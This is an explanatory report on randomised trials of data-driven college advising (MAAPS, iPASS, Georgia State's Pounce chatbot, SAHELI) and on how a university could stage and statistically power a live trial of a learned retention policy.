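All the students had low incomes, were the first in their family to attend college, or both. Ithaka S+R randomly assigned half of them to the programme, which gave each student a dedicated advisor. Most advisors began with 150 students or fewer. The advisors helped students plan their degrees and contacted them when an alert suggested they were going off course. The other half received their university's usual advising.

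The analysis covered 10,037 students after six academic years. Its two primary outcomes, named in advance as the main test, were graduation and persistence. Graduation meant earning a bachelor's degree at any institution by spring 2022. Persistence meant having that degree or being enrolled at least half-time at the end of that term.

| Result | Type of analysis | Students | Usual advising | MAAPS | p-value |
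|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation, all universities | Primary | 10,037 | 70% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Persistence, all universities | Primary | 10,037 | 77% | 76% | 0.11 |
| Graduation, Georgia State | Secondary | 964 | 61% | 68% | 0.018 |
| Graduation, Black students at Georgia State | Secondary follow-up | 418 | 55% | 70% | 0.002 |
| Persistence, UC Riverside | Secondary | 995 | 85% | 80% | 0.060 |
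| Persistence, first-generation students | Exploratory | 5,315 | 76% | 74% | 0.005 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect. Ithaka S+R counted p-values below 0.10 as significant, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05, and neither primary result met it.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of MAAPS on graduation rates, calculated roughly from the published figures, runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1.5. Some universities may have gained more, but an average gain of 5 points across all 11 is very unlikely.

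Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the trial, judged it well conducted but notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the two-year results had appeared. A plan registered that late gives less protection against selective reporting than one registered before any results.

### Georgia State, UC Riverside and the role of chance

Georgia State developed the programme and was the only university to run it for all six years; the other ten stopped after three. Georgia State's graduation rate rose by 7 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 13). Persistence there rose by about 4 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

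Black students accounted for nearly all of the graduation gain. Their graduation rate rose by 15 points, while other students' rate rose by 1, closing a 13-point gap between the groups. Neither the programme's design nor Georgia State's alerts used race, so advising that ignores race can still affect racial groups very differently. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students benefited partly because they received more help. Advisors recorded an average of 47 interventions per Black student and 42 per other student over four years, which seems too small a difference to explain the difference in gains.

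At UC Riverside, persistence was 5 points lower in the MAAPS group than in the usual-advising group, but graduation rates were nearly the same. Most of the difference in persistence came from students who were still enrolled without a degree in spring 2022: 38 in the usual-advising group and 20 in the MAAPS group. Ithaka S+R could not explain the difference. Some of the students who were not enrolled may have been taking a term off.

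Both universities' results could be due to chance. Testing two outcomes at 11 universities makes 22 tests, and at a threshold of 0.10 a programme with no effect anywhere would produce about two significant results on average, which is how many the trial found. If the programme did nothing, the chance that at least one of the 11 universities would have a graduation p-value as low as Georgia State's would be about 18%.

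Georgia State's result is the more credible of the two. The programme started there and lasted longest there, which gave reason to expect a larger effect, and the p-value for Black students was very low. But Ithaka S+R added Black students to its list of subgroups only in its 2021 report, so a new trial is needed to confirm this finding.

Ithaka S+R also tested whether each university's effect differed from the average at the other ten. It reports a difference of 8 points for Georgia State, with a standard error below 1 point. The true uncertainty must be larger, because the Georgia State effect alone has a standard error of 3 points. The Georgia State difference would still be significant with a standard error of about 3 points, but UC Riverside's 3-point difference would not be after the same correction.

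The fall in persistence among first-generation students remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several subgroups, but two other findings weaken this evidence. The effect on these students did not differ significantly from the effect on others, and their graduation rate did not fall. Ithaka S+R acknowledges that the result may be due to chance.

### A registration hold that may have reduced enrolment

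The second large trial tested improvements to an existing technology programme called Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success (iPASS). *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 8,011 students at two public universities, Fresno State in California and UNC Charlotte in North Carolina, and at Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania. All three colleges already had tools such as early alerts and degree planners. For two semesters, students in the enhanced group also got more messages, and many had to attend an advising meeting before they could register for the next semester.

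| College | Advisor meetings in first year, standard and enhanced | Enrolled in third semester, standard and enhanced | Enrolled in fourth semester, standard and enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno | 1.7 and 3.6 | 86.2% and 88.2% | 80.4% and 83.3% |
| Montgomery County | 2.3 and 2.7 | 43.5% and 39.6% | 30.1% and 29.0% |
| Charlotte | 2.4 and 2.6 | 83.1% and 82.9% | 77.7% and 77.6% |

The enhancements did not significantly raise enrolment or credits at any college. At Montgomery County, third-semester enrolment was 3.9 percentage points lower in the enhanced group (p = 0.029), equivalent to about 49 of its 1,248 students. The gap had mostly disappeared by the fourth semester, but students in the enhanced group had earned 0.8 fewer credits on average.

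Miller and colleagues think the registration hold was the likely cause. Advisors at Montgomery County said classes there rarely filled early, so students had little reason to come in before the semester ended. A student who put off the meeting could then find it harder to enrol. The college eventually removed the hold. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the hold was not randomised separately from the other changes in the trial.

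The example matters for a learned policy because a database might record both an optional meeting and one required before registration as "advising meeting". These are different actions, and the required meeting can do harm even if the advice is good. The university should record how it enforces an action as well as what help it offers.

The trial also shows how a prediction model can fail in use. At Charlotte, an error in the model gave many students the wrong probability of graduating, and some strong students entered the trial as a result. Advisors at Charlotte and Montgomery County told the researchers they did not use the risk scores to communicate with students because they considered the scores inaccurate or impossible to act on. Montgomery County's tool was proprietary, so nobody at the college could see which variables had produced a student's score.

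*Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (What Works Clearinghouse, 2021), a US government review of the iPASS trial, gives the trial's design the highest rating. But the trial compared enhanced iPASS with standard iPASS, so the results do not show whether the original technology helped.

### When accurate warnings did not help

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021) reports a trial at a large Dutch university in which a system gave counsellors information about each student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that used it did not reduce first-year dropout or poor academic performance. The study suggests that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations about what to do.

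A better prediction may change little. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students would leave, and the university can help 200. A perfect list includes all 200 leavers, while a weaker list includes 140 of them and 60 students who would have stayed.

| List | Share of leavers kept by the help | Extra students kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5% | 7 |
| Perfect | 5% | 10 |
| Weaker | 15% | 21 |

Perfecting the list keeps three more students enrolled, while improving the help keeps 14 more. Even a perfect list wouldn't keep any more students enrolled if the help had no effect.

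Warnings sent straight to students can also have mixed effects. Berens, Henao and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on Students*, studied a German university that emailed students whom a model flagged as likely to drop out. The average effect was insignificant. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got modestly better grades. Inactive students did not respond. In more structured degree programmes, the probability of dropping out rose slightly.

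Taking fewer exams might help an overloaded student, or it might delay graduation. The change would be a success for a policy if its reward were based on grades, but might be a failure if the reward were based on credits. Postponed exams could also explain the rise in dropout in structured programmes, where a student who postpones one may fall behind in a fixed sequence of courses. Berens and colleagues conclude that warnings must suit both the student's engagement and the programme's structure.

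A trial at Nottingham Trent University compared two responses to an alert: an email alone, or an email and a phone call. *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions*, from TASO, a British centre that studies access to higher education and student outcomes, presents this trial and a second one. The analysis included more than 2,100 students. Engagement was almost the same in both groups, according to Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*. Every group was contacted, so the trial can't show whether both responses helped or neither did. Engagement is also an early outcome, and a student can use the library more without becoming more likely to graduate.

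The Wisconsin school study described earlier was a quasi-experiment, which relies on a natural comparison instead of random assignment. Perdomo and colleagues had outcomes for about 215,000 pupils, but the comparison at the high-risk cut-off used only the 1,888 closest to it. Partly for this reason, the estimated gain of 5 points in on-time graduation was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The estimated gain from moving a pupil from the low-risk to the moderate-risk category, about 2 points, was also too uncertain to rule this out.

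A gain of 5 points from a label would be surprisingly large. Perdomo and colleagues point out that 5 points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The state's predictions were reasonably accurate, giving a randomly chosen graduate a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record the help that followed. Even a precise estimate of the label's effect would therefore not have shown which help, if any, had worked.

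Randomised trials of school warning systems have not filled this gap. Perdomo and colleagues cite one with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### A chatbot that raised enrolment

Georgia State had a clearer success with a narrower problem. Some students accept a place at a university but never arrive, often because they miss a step such as submitting a financial aid form. In 2016 the university tested a chatbot called Pounce, which texted admitted students between April and August. Pounce used university records to remind students only of tasks they had not finished. It answered common questions automatically and passed the rest to staff. People wrote the message sequences and corrected the chatbot's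 mistakes, so Pounce was also not a reinforcement-learning policy choosing among kinds of help.

The trial randomly assigned 7,489 admitted students to receive either Pounce's messages or the usual communications. Among the 1,948 who had already committed to Georgia State, enrolment was 3.3 percentage points higher with the messages (87.9% versus 84.6%), with a 95% interval from close to zero to about 6 points. Committed students who received the messages were also about 4 points more likely to submit a final school transcript and 6 points more likely to complete loan counselling. This is consistent with the explanation that the reminders worked by helping students complete the steps to enrol. Among students who had not committed to Georgia State, the messages made no clear difference to enrolment.

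Some of the gain came from students who would otherwise have enrolled at another college. Among the committed students, enrolment at two-year colleges fell by 1.3 points. Enrolment at any college rose by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. A reward based on enrolment at Georgia State would therefore have made the chatbot look more effective than one based on enrolment at any college.

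Pounce dealt with a known list of tasks, and the university's data showed which ones each student had left undone. A student considering leaving in the second year may have no unfinished form to be reminded about. The trial measured whether students started university, so it gives no evidence on whether they later graduated. The software cost $7 to $15 per student per year, excluding staff time.

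### Does weak delivery explain the disappointing results?

Supporters of data-driven advising can argue, with good evidence, that most of these trials never gave the idea a fair test. Eight MAAPS universities gave students a second advisor alongside their departmental one. Students often preferred the departmental advisor, and some did not understand what the second was for. At four universities, between a third and half of the students in the programme had not met their MAAPS advisor in person after two years. Several universities lacked a useful alert system at first, and staff losses at six led to much larger caseloads. The pandemic disrupted the last two and a half years of the study.

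The iPASS enhancements also changed little for most students. They added fewer than two advisor meetings in the first year at Fresno and fewer than one at the other colleges. Advisors used some of the new methods with the comparison group too, because they did not want to treat their students differently.

Much more intensive programmes have produced better results. Miller and colleagues cite a trial of Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP) at the City University of New York, in which students met advisors an average of 38 times in their first year, about 32 more than the comparison group. The programme nearly doubled graduation rates. ASAP also provided other support, so the meetings may not explain all of the improvement.

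Other evidence fits the delivery explanation less well. Georgia State's advisors did not contact students more often than MAAPS advisors elsewhere, so the amount of contact cannot explain its better result. Ithaka S+R credits Georgia State's alert tools, support systems and central advising office, which made the new advisor each student's only advisor. One other university gave each student a single advisor and had no significant gain, but it was short of staff and slow to set up alerts.

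At Fresno, more than 90% of the enhanced group met an advisor in each of the first two semesters, compared with about half of the comparison group. Fourth-semester enrolment was 2.9 percentage points higher in the enhanced group, but the 95% interval runs from about -1 to 7, which is consistent with a useful effect or with none. In the Detroit programme described earlier, most enrolled students met a coach at least six times each semester, but the programme did not clearly raise the share who earned a credential.

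The researchers did not randomise delivery in any of these comparisons, and they proposed weak delivery as an explanation after seeing the results. A direct test would randomly assign students to different intensities of the same programme. The evidence suggests that weak delivery explains part of the disappointing results, but it does not establish that good delivery would have produced a gain.

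The explanation is also less reassuring to a university than it may seem. The MAAPS universities had volunteered, received a federal grant and spent a year preparing. If ten of them still could not deliver the programme as well as Georgia State did, another university should expect similar problems. Its decision should depend on the effect its own staff would achieve in ordinary conditions.

A better argument for a learned policy is that it would recommend specific help, whereas most of these systems identified students who needed attention and left advisors to decide how to help them. The Dutch study proposed something similar. Such recommendations could make advising more effective if the university already offers help that works for some students. They would not give advisors more time, make students attend meetings, or improve help that doesn't work for any student.

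### What another university should expect

These trials give little reason to expect a large average gain. The higher estimate for the Espírito Santo policy implies a gain of 25 percentage points if half of students currently graduate. The best university-wide result in MAAPS was a 7-point gain at Georgia State after six years of intensive advising, and the average gain across all 11 universities was about zero.

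Better targeting can also add only a fraction of what the help itself achieves. With the New York reminders, the best way of choosing half the students achieved 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half. If helping everyone would raise retention by 2 percentage points, the same improvement in targeting would raise the gain from helping half of them from 1 point to 1.5. Evaluators should therefore check an offline forecast of a 10-point gain for confounding, poor support or model error before treating it as a likely result.

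Results from one university are an unreliable guide to another. At Georgia State, MAAPS raised the graduation rate by an estimated 7 points. At the other ten universities, the rate averaged about 1 point lower with MAAPS than without it, with a rough interval from -3 to +1. Estimates for those ten ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. With about 900 students per university, most of that variation could be chance, but none of the ten showed a gain like Georgia State's.

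The same action can also have different effects in different places. All three iPASS colleges used registration holds, but only the community college had a significant fall in enrolment. At the German university, the effect of one kind of email varied between degree programmes. A policy trained on Fresno's records might learn that compulsory meetings are harmless and then recommend them at a college where they keep students from registering.

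Three Ohio colleges copied ASAP successfully and also achieved large increases in graduation. The programme they adopted was demanding. It required students to meet an advisor twice a month in the first semester, and more than 60% met theirs at least six times in that period. A university that bought a learned policy as software would still have to provide the advisors and support for students.

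## Designing a staged live trial

A university has to use a learned policy to find out whether it works with its own advisors and students. It can limit the harm from a bad policy by testing in stages and expanding the policy to more students only after it passes a cheaper or safer test.

Zhao's six-rung "evidence ladder" for reinforcement learning in healthcare is a useful model. The first four rungs cover the problem definition, causal assumptions, off-policy evaluation and stress tests. The fifth is a prospective study, which follows people forward from the decision, and the sixth is monitoring after launch. Within the fifth rung, Zhao recommends moving from replay to silent use, then limited advice for staff, and finally a controlled trial. The table adapts this sequence to a university.

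| Stage | What the university does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Applies the finished policy to the records of a later intake | The offline estimate is at least as good as current practice and a simple rule, and few choices lack support |
| Shadow mode | Runs the policy on live data for a term without acting on its recommendations | Recommendations arrive on time for nearly all students and fit the staff hours available |
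| Pilot | Shows recommendations to a few advisors, who approve or reject each one | No serious errors occur, and advisors accept enough recommendations for a trial to detect an effect |
| Randomised trial | Compares the policy with current practice and a simple rule | The confidence interval for the gain over current practice lies above zero, the policy justifies its extra cost over the simple rule, and every group meets its harm limit |
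| Gradual extension | Adds departments in random order | The gain persists as workloads change |

The university should set a numerical threshold for each condition before the stage begins. For example, "few choices" might mean fewer than 2% overall and in every student group.

The ladder describes good evidence rather than normal medical practice, which often skips the later stages. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States were linked to registered prospective trials.

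Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. A mistaken invitation to tutoring does little damage, so a university can randomise invitations sooner than a hospital could randomise drug doses. But the university would wait much longer for results. If it ran shadow mode in autumn 2027 and a pilot in spring 2028, it could randomise its autumn 2028 intake. It would learn in autumn 2029 how many of those students had returned, and in 2034 how many had graduated within six years.

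### Replay and shadow mode

Replay should test the whole procedure that will go live, including its cut-offs. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) shows how to do this for a model that predicts which programming students will keep failing a task. The researchers set the alert threshold at the 80th percentile of risk in one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. They also compared the model with simple counts of failures and attempts, with the same number of alerts for each method.

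Shadow mode means running the policy on live data and recording its recommendations without acting on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how researchers ran the trials and a lack of clear guidelines.

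*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what the silent stage should check in medicine, including missing data, delays, performance in subgroups and how often patients differ from those in the training data. A university should also check the demand for staff time. Suppose a policy recommends an average of 300 advising meetings a week, and the advisors can hold 400. If the policy recommends 900 in the week after midterm grades, more than half of those students will have to wait. A silent stage that covers a full term would reveal this peak in demand.

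A shadow run can't show whether the recommendations help, because nobody acts on them. It also raises an ethical question if the policy picks out a student who seems to be in serious trouble. The university should decide beforehand which warnings staff must see, and record each time someone acts on one.

### The pilot

In the pilot, a few advisors see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. The university learns how long each decision takes, how often advisors disagree and why.

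A pilot is too small to measure retention. With 150 students in each of two groups and retention near 75%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. A pilot can reveal common errors, but not rare ones. If advisors review 300 recommendations and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%.

### Randomising students, advisors or campuses

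Randomising individual students gives the most precise result for a given sample size. But if an advisor has students in both groups, what the advisor learns from the recommendations can affect the comparison students too. A similar overlap occurred in the iPASS trial.

Advisors may also respond differently as they see more of the algorithm's advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They show that randomising single decisions gives biased results if people come to rely on the advice too much, grow tired of it, or gradually learn when to trust it.

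For example, suppose that following a recommendation raises a student's chance of staying by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that advisors follow 60% of recommendations when they see them for half their students, but tire of the recommendations and follow only 40% when they see them for every student. A trial that randomised students would find a gain of 3 points, but a full launch would produce a gain of 2.

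Randomising advisors avoids this problem, since each advisor sees recommendations for all of their students or none. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that education trials tend to randomise students or classes even when the tool is meant for teachers or counsellors. Schechtman and colleagues also suggest assigning students to advisors at random, which would help separate the effect of the tool from that of the advisor's own judgement.

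Wang and Baiocchi propose a more complex design in which some advisors always have the tool, some never do, some start late and some stop early. Researchers can use it to test whether advisors become worse at making decisions without the tool after relying on it. But fewer advisors then contribute to the main comparison, so they suggest considering the simpler design when there are few decision-makers. Most universities will have few advisors.

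Randomising whole campuses prevents advisors from sharing methods across groups, but it requires more campuses than almost any university has.

### How many students a trial needs

The number of students needed in each group, if the university randomises individuals, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the retention rate under current practice and $p_2$ is the rate under the policy. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 75% to 78%, the formula gives about 3,130 students per group.

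Randomising advisors requires more students, because students with the same advisor tend to have similar results. The number must be multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of students per advisor and $\rho$ is the within-caseload correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between caseloads. With 150 students per advisor and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.49. A correlation that sounds negligible therefore more than doubles the size of the trial.

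| Rise in retention to detect | Students per group, randomising students | Students per group, randomising advisors | Advisors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 76% | 29,000 | 72,300 | 482 |
| 75% to 77% | 7,150 | 17,800 | 119 |
| 75% to 78% | 3,130 | 7,800 | 52 |
| 75% to 80% | 1,090 | 2,720 | 19 |

Larger caseloads help only a little. At a correlation of 0.01, an advisor with 150 students adds as much information as 60 independent students, and no caseload can raise that above 100. The same limit applies to campuses. With 5,000 students on each campus and the same correlation, detecting a 3-point rise would take 32 campuses per group.

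If advisors follow only half of the recommendations and the effect falls from 3 points to 1.5, the trial needs about 12,800 students per group instead of 3,130. Planners should therefore account for the pilot's acceptance rate when they calculate the sample size. To choose a realistic effect size, they can use *Empirical Benchmarks for Planning and Interpreting Causal Effects of Community College Interventions*, which reports the range of effects found in randomised trials of 39 programmes.

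A trial needs ten times the intake, or about 31,300 students in each arm, to measure the effect on a group that makes up a tenth of students as precisely as the overall effect. Testing whether a policy harms the group can take even more students. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a new way of assigning help passes only if the one-sided 95% lower limit on its effect rules out a retention loss of 2 points or more for each group. If a policy has no effect on a group, the trial needs about 5,800 of the group's students in each arm to give the policy an 80% chance of passing for that group. If the policy raises the group's retention by 3 points, about 890 are enough.

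Few universities can run a trial of this size alone. The others can combine several intakes, join with other universities, or test a more intensive form of help that might have a larger effect. A smaller trial can still rule out a large loss, but finding no significant difference would not prove that the policy is harmless.

### A fair comparison with a simple rule

The trial should allot the same staff hours per student to the policy, current practice and the simple rule. Otherwise a gain might come from extra hours rather than from the policy's choices.

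The nearest working model for a retention policy is SAHELI, a system that had much the same task in a maternal health programme in India. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Decisions and Deployment*. Women had signed up for automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care, but many stopped listening, so each week SAHELI chose which women would get a call from a health worker. It used past records to estimate how a call would change each woman's chance of listening from week to week, then picked the women for whom a call would add the most listening over time, up to the number of calls the staff could make.

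A seven-week trial divided 23,003 women into three groups. Staff chose whom to call using the learned policy in one group and round robin, a simple rule that goes through the women in a set order, in another. The third group received no calls. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the original account of the trial, reports that staff called equal numbers of women each week in the two groups that received calls.

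| Comparison | Reduction in lost engagement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy and no calls | 32% | 0.044 |
| Round robin and no calls | 5% | 0.74 |
| Learned policy and round robin | 28% | 0.098 |

The round-robin group was needed to tell whether the gain came from the choice of women or just from the calls. The results favour the learned policy over round-robin, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the learned policy is better than no calls.

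A university faces the same difficulty. If retention is 75% under current practice, 77% under a simple rule and 78% under a learned policy, a trial would need about 27,000 students per group to distinguish the policy from the rule. A trial designed to compare the policy with current practice would probably not show whether the policy is better than the rule. The university could then reasonably choose the rule, which is cheaper to run and easier to check.

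Trials of scarce help are also noisy because most people in each group get no help. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) points out that the outcomes of people whom two policies would treat alike add random variation without helping to show which policy is better. The paper's method averages out some of this variation. Applied to the Indian trial, it raised the estimate of engagement drops prevented from 622 to 815.

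A simpler method is to run the policy silently on the comparison group and note whom it would have chosen. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, compare those people with the ones the policy chose in its own group:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} Y_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{would have been chosen}} Y_j\right)$$

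Here $k$ is the number of people chosen in each group and $Y$ is the outcome. In their experiments, this usually cut the width of the confidence intervals by more than half.

Suppose a policy picks 300 of 3,000 students for coaching, which raises their retention from 60% to 70%, while the comparison group gets no coaching. Across all 3,000 students, the gain is 1 point with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the trial would probably miss it. Comparing the 300 with the 300 students the policy would have picked in the comparison group gives a gain of 10 points with a margin of error of about 7.6. This works only if the students who were not chosen fare the same in both groups. They might not if advisors took time from them to coach the chosen students.

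A later SAHELI trial used such a list to measure health behaviour. About three months after the women's due dates, interviewers asked whether they were still taking calcium pills. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 among women chosen for a call and 0.24 among their counterparts (p = 0.041). Only about half the women contacted completed the interview. The result suggests that calls helped the women the policy chose, but not that the policy chose better than round robin would have.

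### Analysing everyone as assigned

The main analysis should count every student in the group to which the university assigned them, whether or not they got the help. Suppose a policy has no effect, and 75% of students in each group stay. In the policy group, 600 of 1,000 students attend the recommended meeting, and 85% of them stay, compared with 60% of those who don't attend. Comparing only the students who attended with the other group would show a false gain of 10 points, because students who were already more committed were more likely to attend.

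Advisors may reject some of the policy's recommendations. A university deciding whether to launch the policy therefore needs to measure the effect of giving advisors access to it, including the cases where they reject its recommendations. *Better Together?* (2025) measured the effect of access in a field experiment on child protection because staff were free to ignore the algorithm.

Students who leave the study can also distort the result. In the 11-university MAAPS trial, Ithaka S+R left out students who had died or opted out, which removed 294 students from the programme group but only 158 from the comparison group. Although this difference is small by the usual standards, including the 136 extra students would have lowered the programme group's graduation rate by almost 2 points if none of them had graduated. That is a large change in a trial meant to detect a gain of 3 points. A university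 can reduce this risk by letting students refuse the help but keeping their enrolment records in the analysis, unless they object to that too.

### When one student's help is another's loss

If the same advisors serve both groups, the policy can appear to work by taking help away from the comparison students. Statisticians call it interference when one person's assignment affects another person's outcome.

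Suppose 2,000 students share a team of advisors, and 75% would stay under current practice. The university uses the policy for half of them. Advisors spend more time on these students, 78% of whom stay, and less on the others, 73% of whom stay. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 5 percentage points, but overall, 1,510 students stayed instead of 1,500, a gain of half a point.

To measure any loss to students who are not on the policy, the university needs some advising teams that don't use it. Suppose 75% of students in those teams stay, while in the other teams 78% of policy students and 73% of the rest stay. The policy students then gained 3 points and the others in their teams lost 2. The university should choose at random which teams use the policy, and then randomise students within those teams. It should also log waiting times, cancelled meetings and advisor hours for all students,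 since these may show that one group is losing help before retention figures do.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes a related "cannibalization effect", which arises when capacity is limited and people don't always comply with recommendations. For example, a university advising office might invite more students than it can see because it expects some not to come. If more come than expected, students who would gain little could take appointments from those who would gain more.

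Limited staff time can also make a larger trial less informative. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models programmes in which people wait for help from a fixed number of staff. Once staff are busy enough, adding participants lengthens the wait and shrinks the effect. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that advisors can properly coach up to 1,500 students, that proper coaching raises retention from 75% to 80%, and that the effect shrinks in proportion when advisors coach more students than that.

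| Students per group | Gain in retention | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 5 points | 64% |
| 1,500 | 5 points | 91% |
| 3,000 | 2.5 points | 62% |
| 6,000 | 1.25 points | 36% |

Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting the level of service alongside the result, because a trial may find no effect if too few staff were available to deliver good help. *Incorporating therapist capacity, availability and turnover in trials of therapist-delivered interventions* (2026) uses simulations that include staff turnover to check whether a trial design can recruit on time and still estimate effects reliably. A university could run similar simulations with its own advisors' caseloads and turnover rates.

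### When an early outcome can stand in for graduation

In a trial, next-year enrolment is known long before graduation. To predict the effect on graduation, analysts use a surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and background characteristics. Suppose 75% of past students who returned for a second year graduated, compared with 5% of those who didn't return. A 3-point increase in the percentage of students who return would then predict a 2.1-point increase in the graduation rate. But if only 40% of the extra students who return graduate, the true increase is about 1 point.

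The prediction is right only under two strong conditions, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024): no hidden factor may influence both the early and late outcomes, and the help must affect the late outcome only through the early ones. If either condition fails, the prediction can be too high or too low, and a policy can even improve the early outcome while worsening the later one. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tested the standard surrogate index method on a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American job training programme, and found that it substantially underestimated the effects on fourth-year earnings and employment.

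The best evidence for using next-year enrolment as an early substitute for graduation is a set of past trials in which similar help changed both outcomes by consistent amounts. MDRC has records from 31 higher-education trials with 67,400 students, and has used them to study what happens to effects after programmes end. Without evidence from such trials, next-year enrolment can justify continuing or stopping a trial, but not a claim about graduation. The university should keep following the same students until they graduate, which costs little if it uses existing enrolment records.

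### Fixing the plan and the policy

Before assigning the first student, the university should publish the main outcome, the comparisons, the student groups it will check, the sample size and the stopping rules. Otherwise, in a trial with two comparisons, three outcomes and five student groups, it could choose which of 30 results to report.

The university should also freeze the policy during the trial. If it retrains the policy halfway through, the result will average the effects of two policies, and the university may launch one that only half the students received. If it has to correct a fault, it should record the change and the date, and analysts should report the results from before and after the change separately. If the change is major, the university should run a new trial.

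### Stopping rules for harm

Some problems justify stopping the trial immediately, without a statistical test. These include messages sent to the wrong students, a fault that cancels a student's aid, and recommendations that advisors cannot see in time.

A gradual fall in retention is harder to detect, and checking the results more often increases the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, a policy with no effect has about a 14% chance of showing a significant difference at some point. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

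The university may want to stop the trial because of harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare success. Suppose the trial covers two intakes, and results for the first, with 1,565 students per group, arrive as the second begins. The table shows how two possible rules would apply at that point.

| Stop if the estimated loss exceeds | Chance of stopping a harmless policy with no effect | Chance of stopping a policy that lowers retention by 3 points |
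|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.5% | About half |
| 2 points | 10% | About three-quarters |

The stricter rule would fail to stop a seriously harmful policy about half the time. The looser one protects more students but is more likely to end a trial of a harmless policy. People who did not build the policy should choose and apply the rule.

Retention figures come too late to protect the first intake, because those students will already have spent a year under the policy. The university should therefore also watch for mid-term withdrawals, missed registrations and longer waits. At Montgomery County Community College, for example, monitoring registrations might have shown the possible harm from the compulsory advising meeting before the next semester began.

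### Repeated randomisation and adaptive trials

A university can test messages in a micro-randomised trial, which randomises the same student many times. Each week, for example, the software could decide at random whether to send a student a reminder about tutoring, and record whether the student books a session within three days. Detecting a rise in the booking rate from 20% to 23% takes about 5,900 of these decisions. If one week's message did not affect the next week's result, 590 students would provide that many in ten weeks.

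The design can show which message works and whether reminders lose their effect when students get many of them, but not whether the messages improve retention, because every student receives a mixture. Zhao recommends reporting the randomisation probabilities and any limits on how often people are contacted as part of the policy.

Adaptive trials change the assignment probabilities as results come in, so that more students get the option that seems to work best. This suits trials of messages, whose results arrive within days. It helps little when the outcome is graduation, because the university will have assigned every student before it has any results.

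Changing the assignment probabilities between intakes can also mislead an analyst who pools the results. Suppose a policy has no effect and is tried on two intakes of 1,000 students each. In the first, half the students are on the policy and 80% of the intake stays. In the second, 80% are on the policy and 70% of the intake stays. The pooled retention rate is 73.8% with the policy and 77.1% without it, so the policy appears to lower retention by more than 3 points. The difference disappears when the analyst compares students within each intake.

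### Consent and the ethics of a lottery

The main objection to a randomised trial is that some students will miss out on help they need. If the university already has good evidence that the help works, and enough staff to give it to everyone, it should give it to everyone. But when places are scarce, some students will miss out however the university fills them. A lottery gives eligible students an equal chance of getting help and lets the university test whether the help works. In MAAPS, about 20,000 students were eligible, and Ithaka S+R selected about 11,000 of them at random for the study.

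The comparison group should keep all the help it would normally get, as it did in MAAPS. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* also reports that women in every group continued to receive the automated health messages. Advisors should be free to help any student in an emergency, regardless of the group the student was randomly assigned to. The university should record any such help and keep the student in the assigned group for the analysis.

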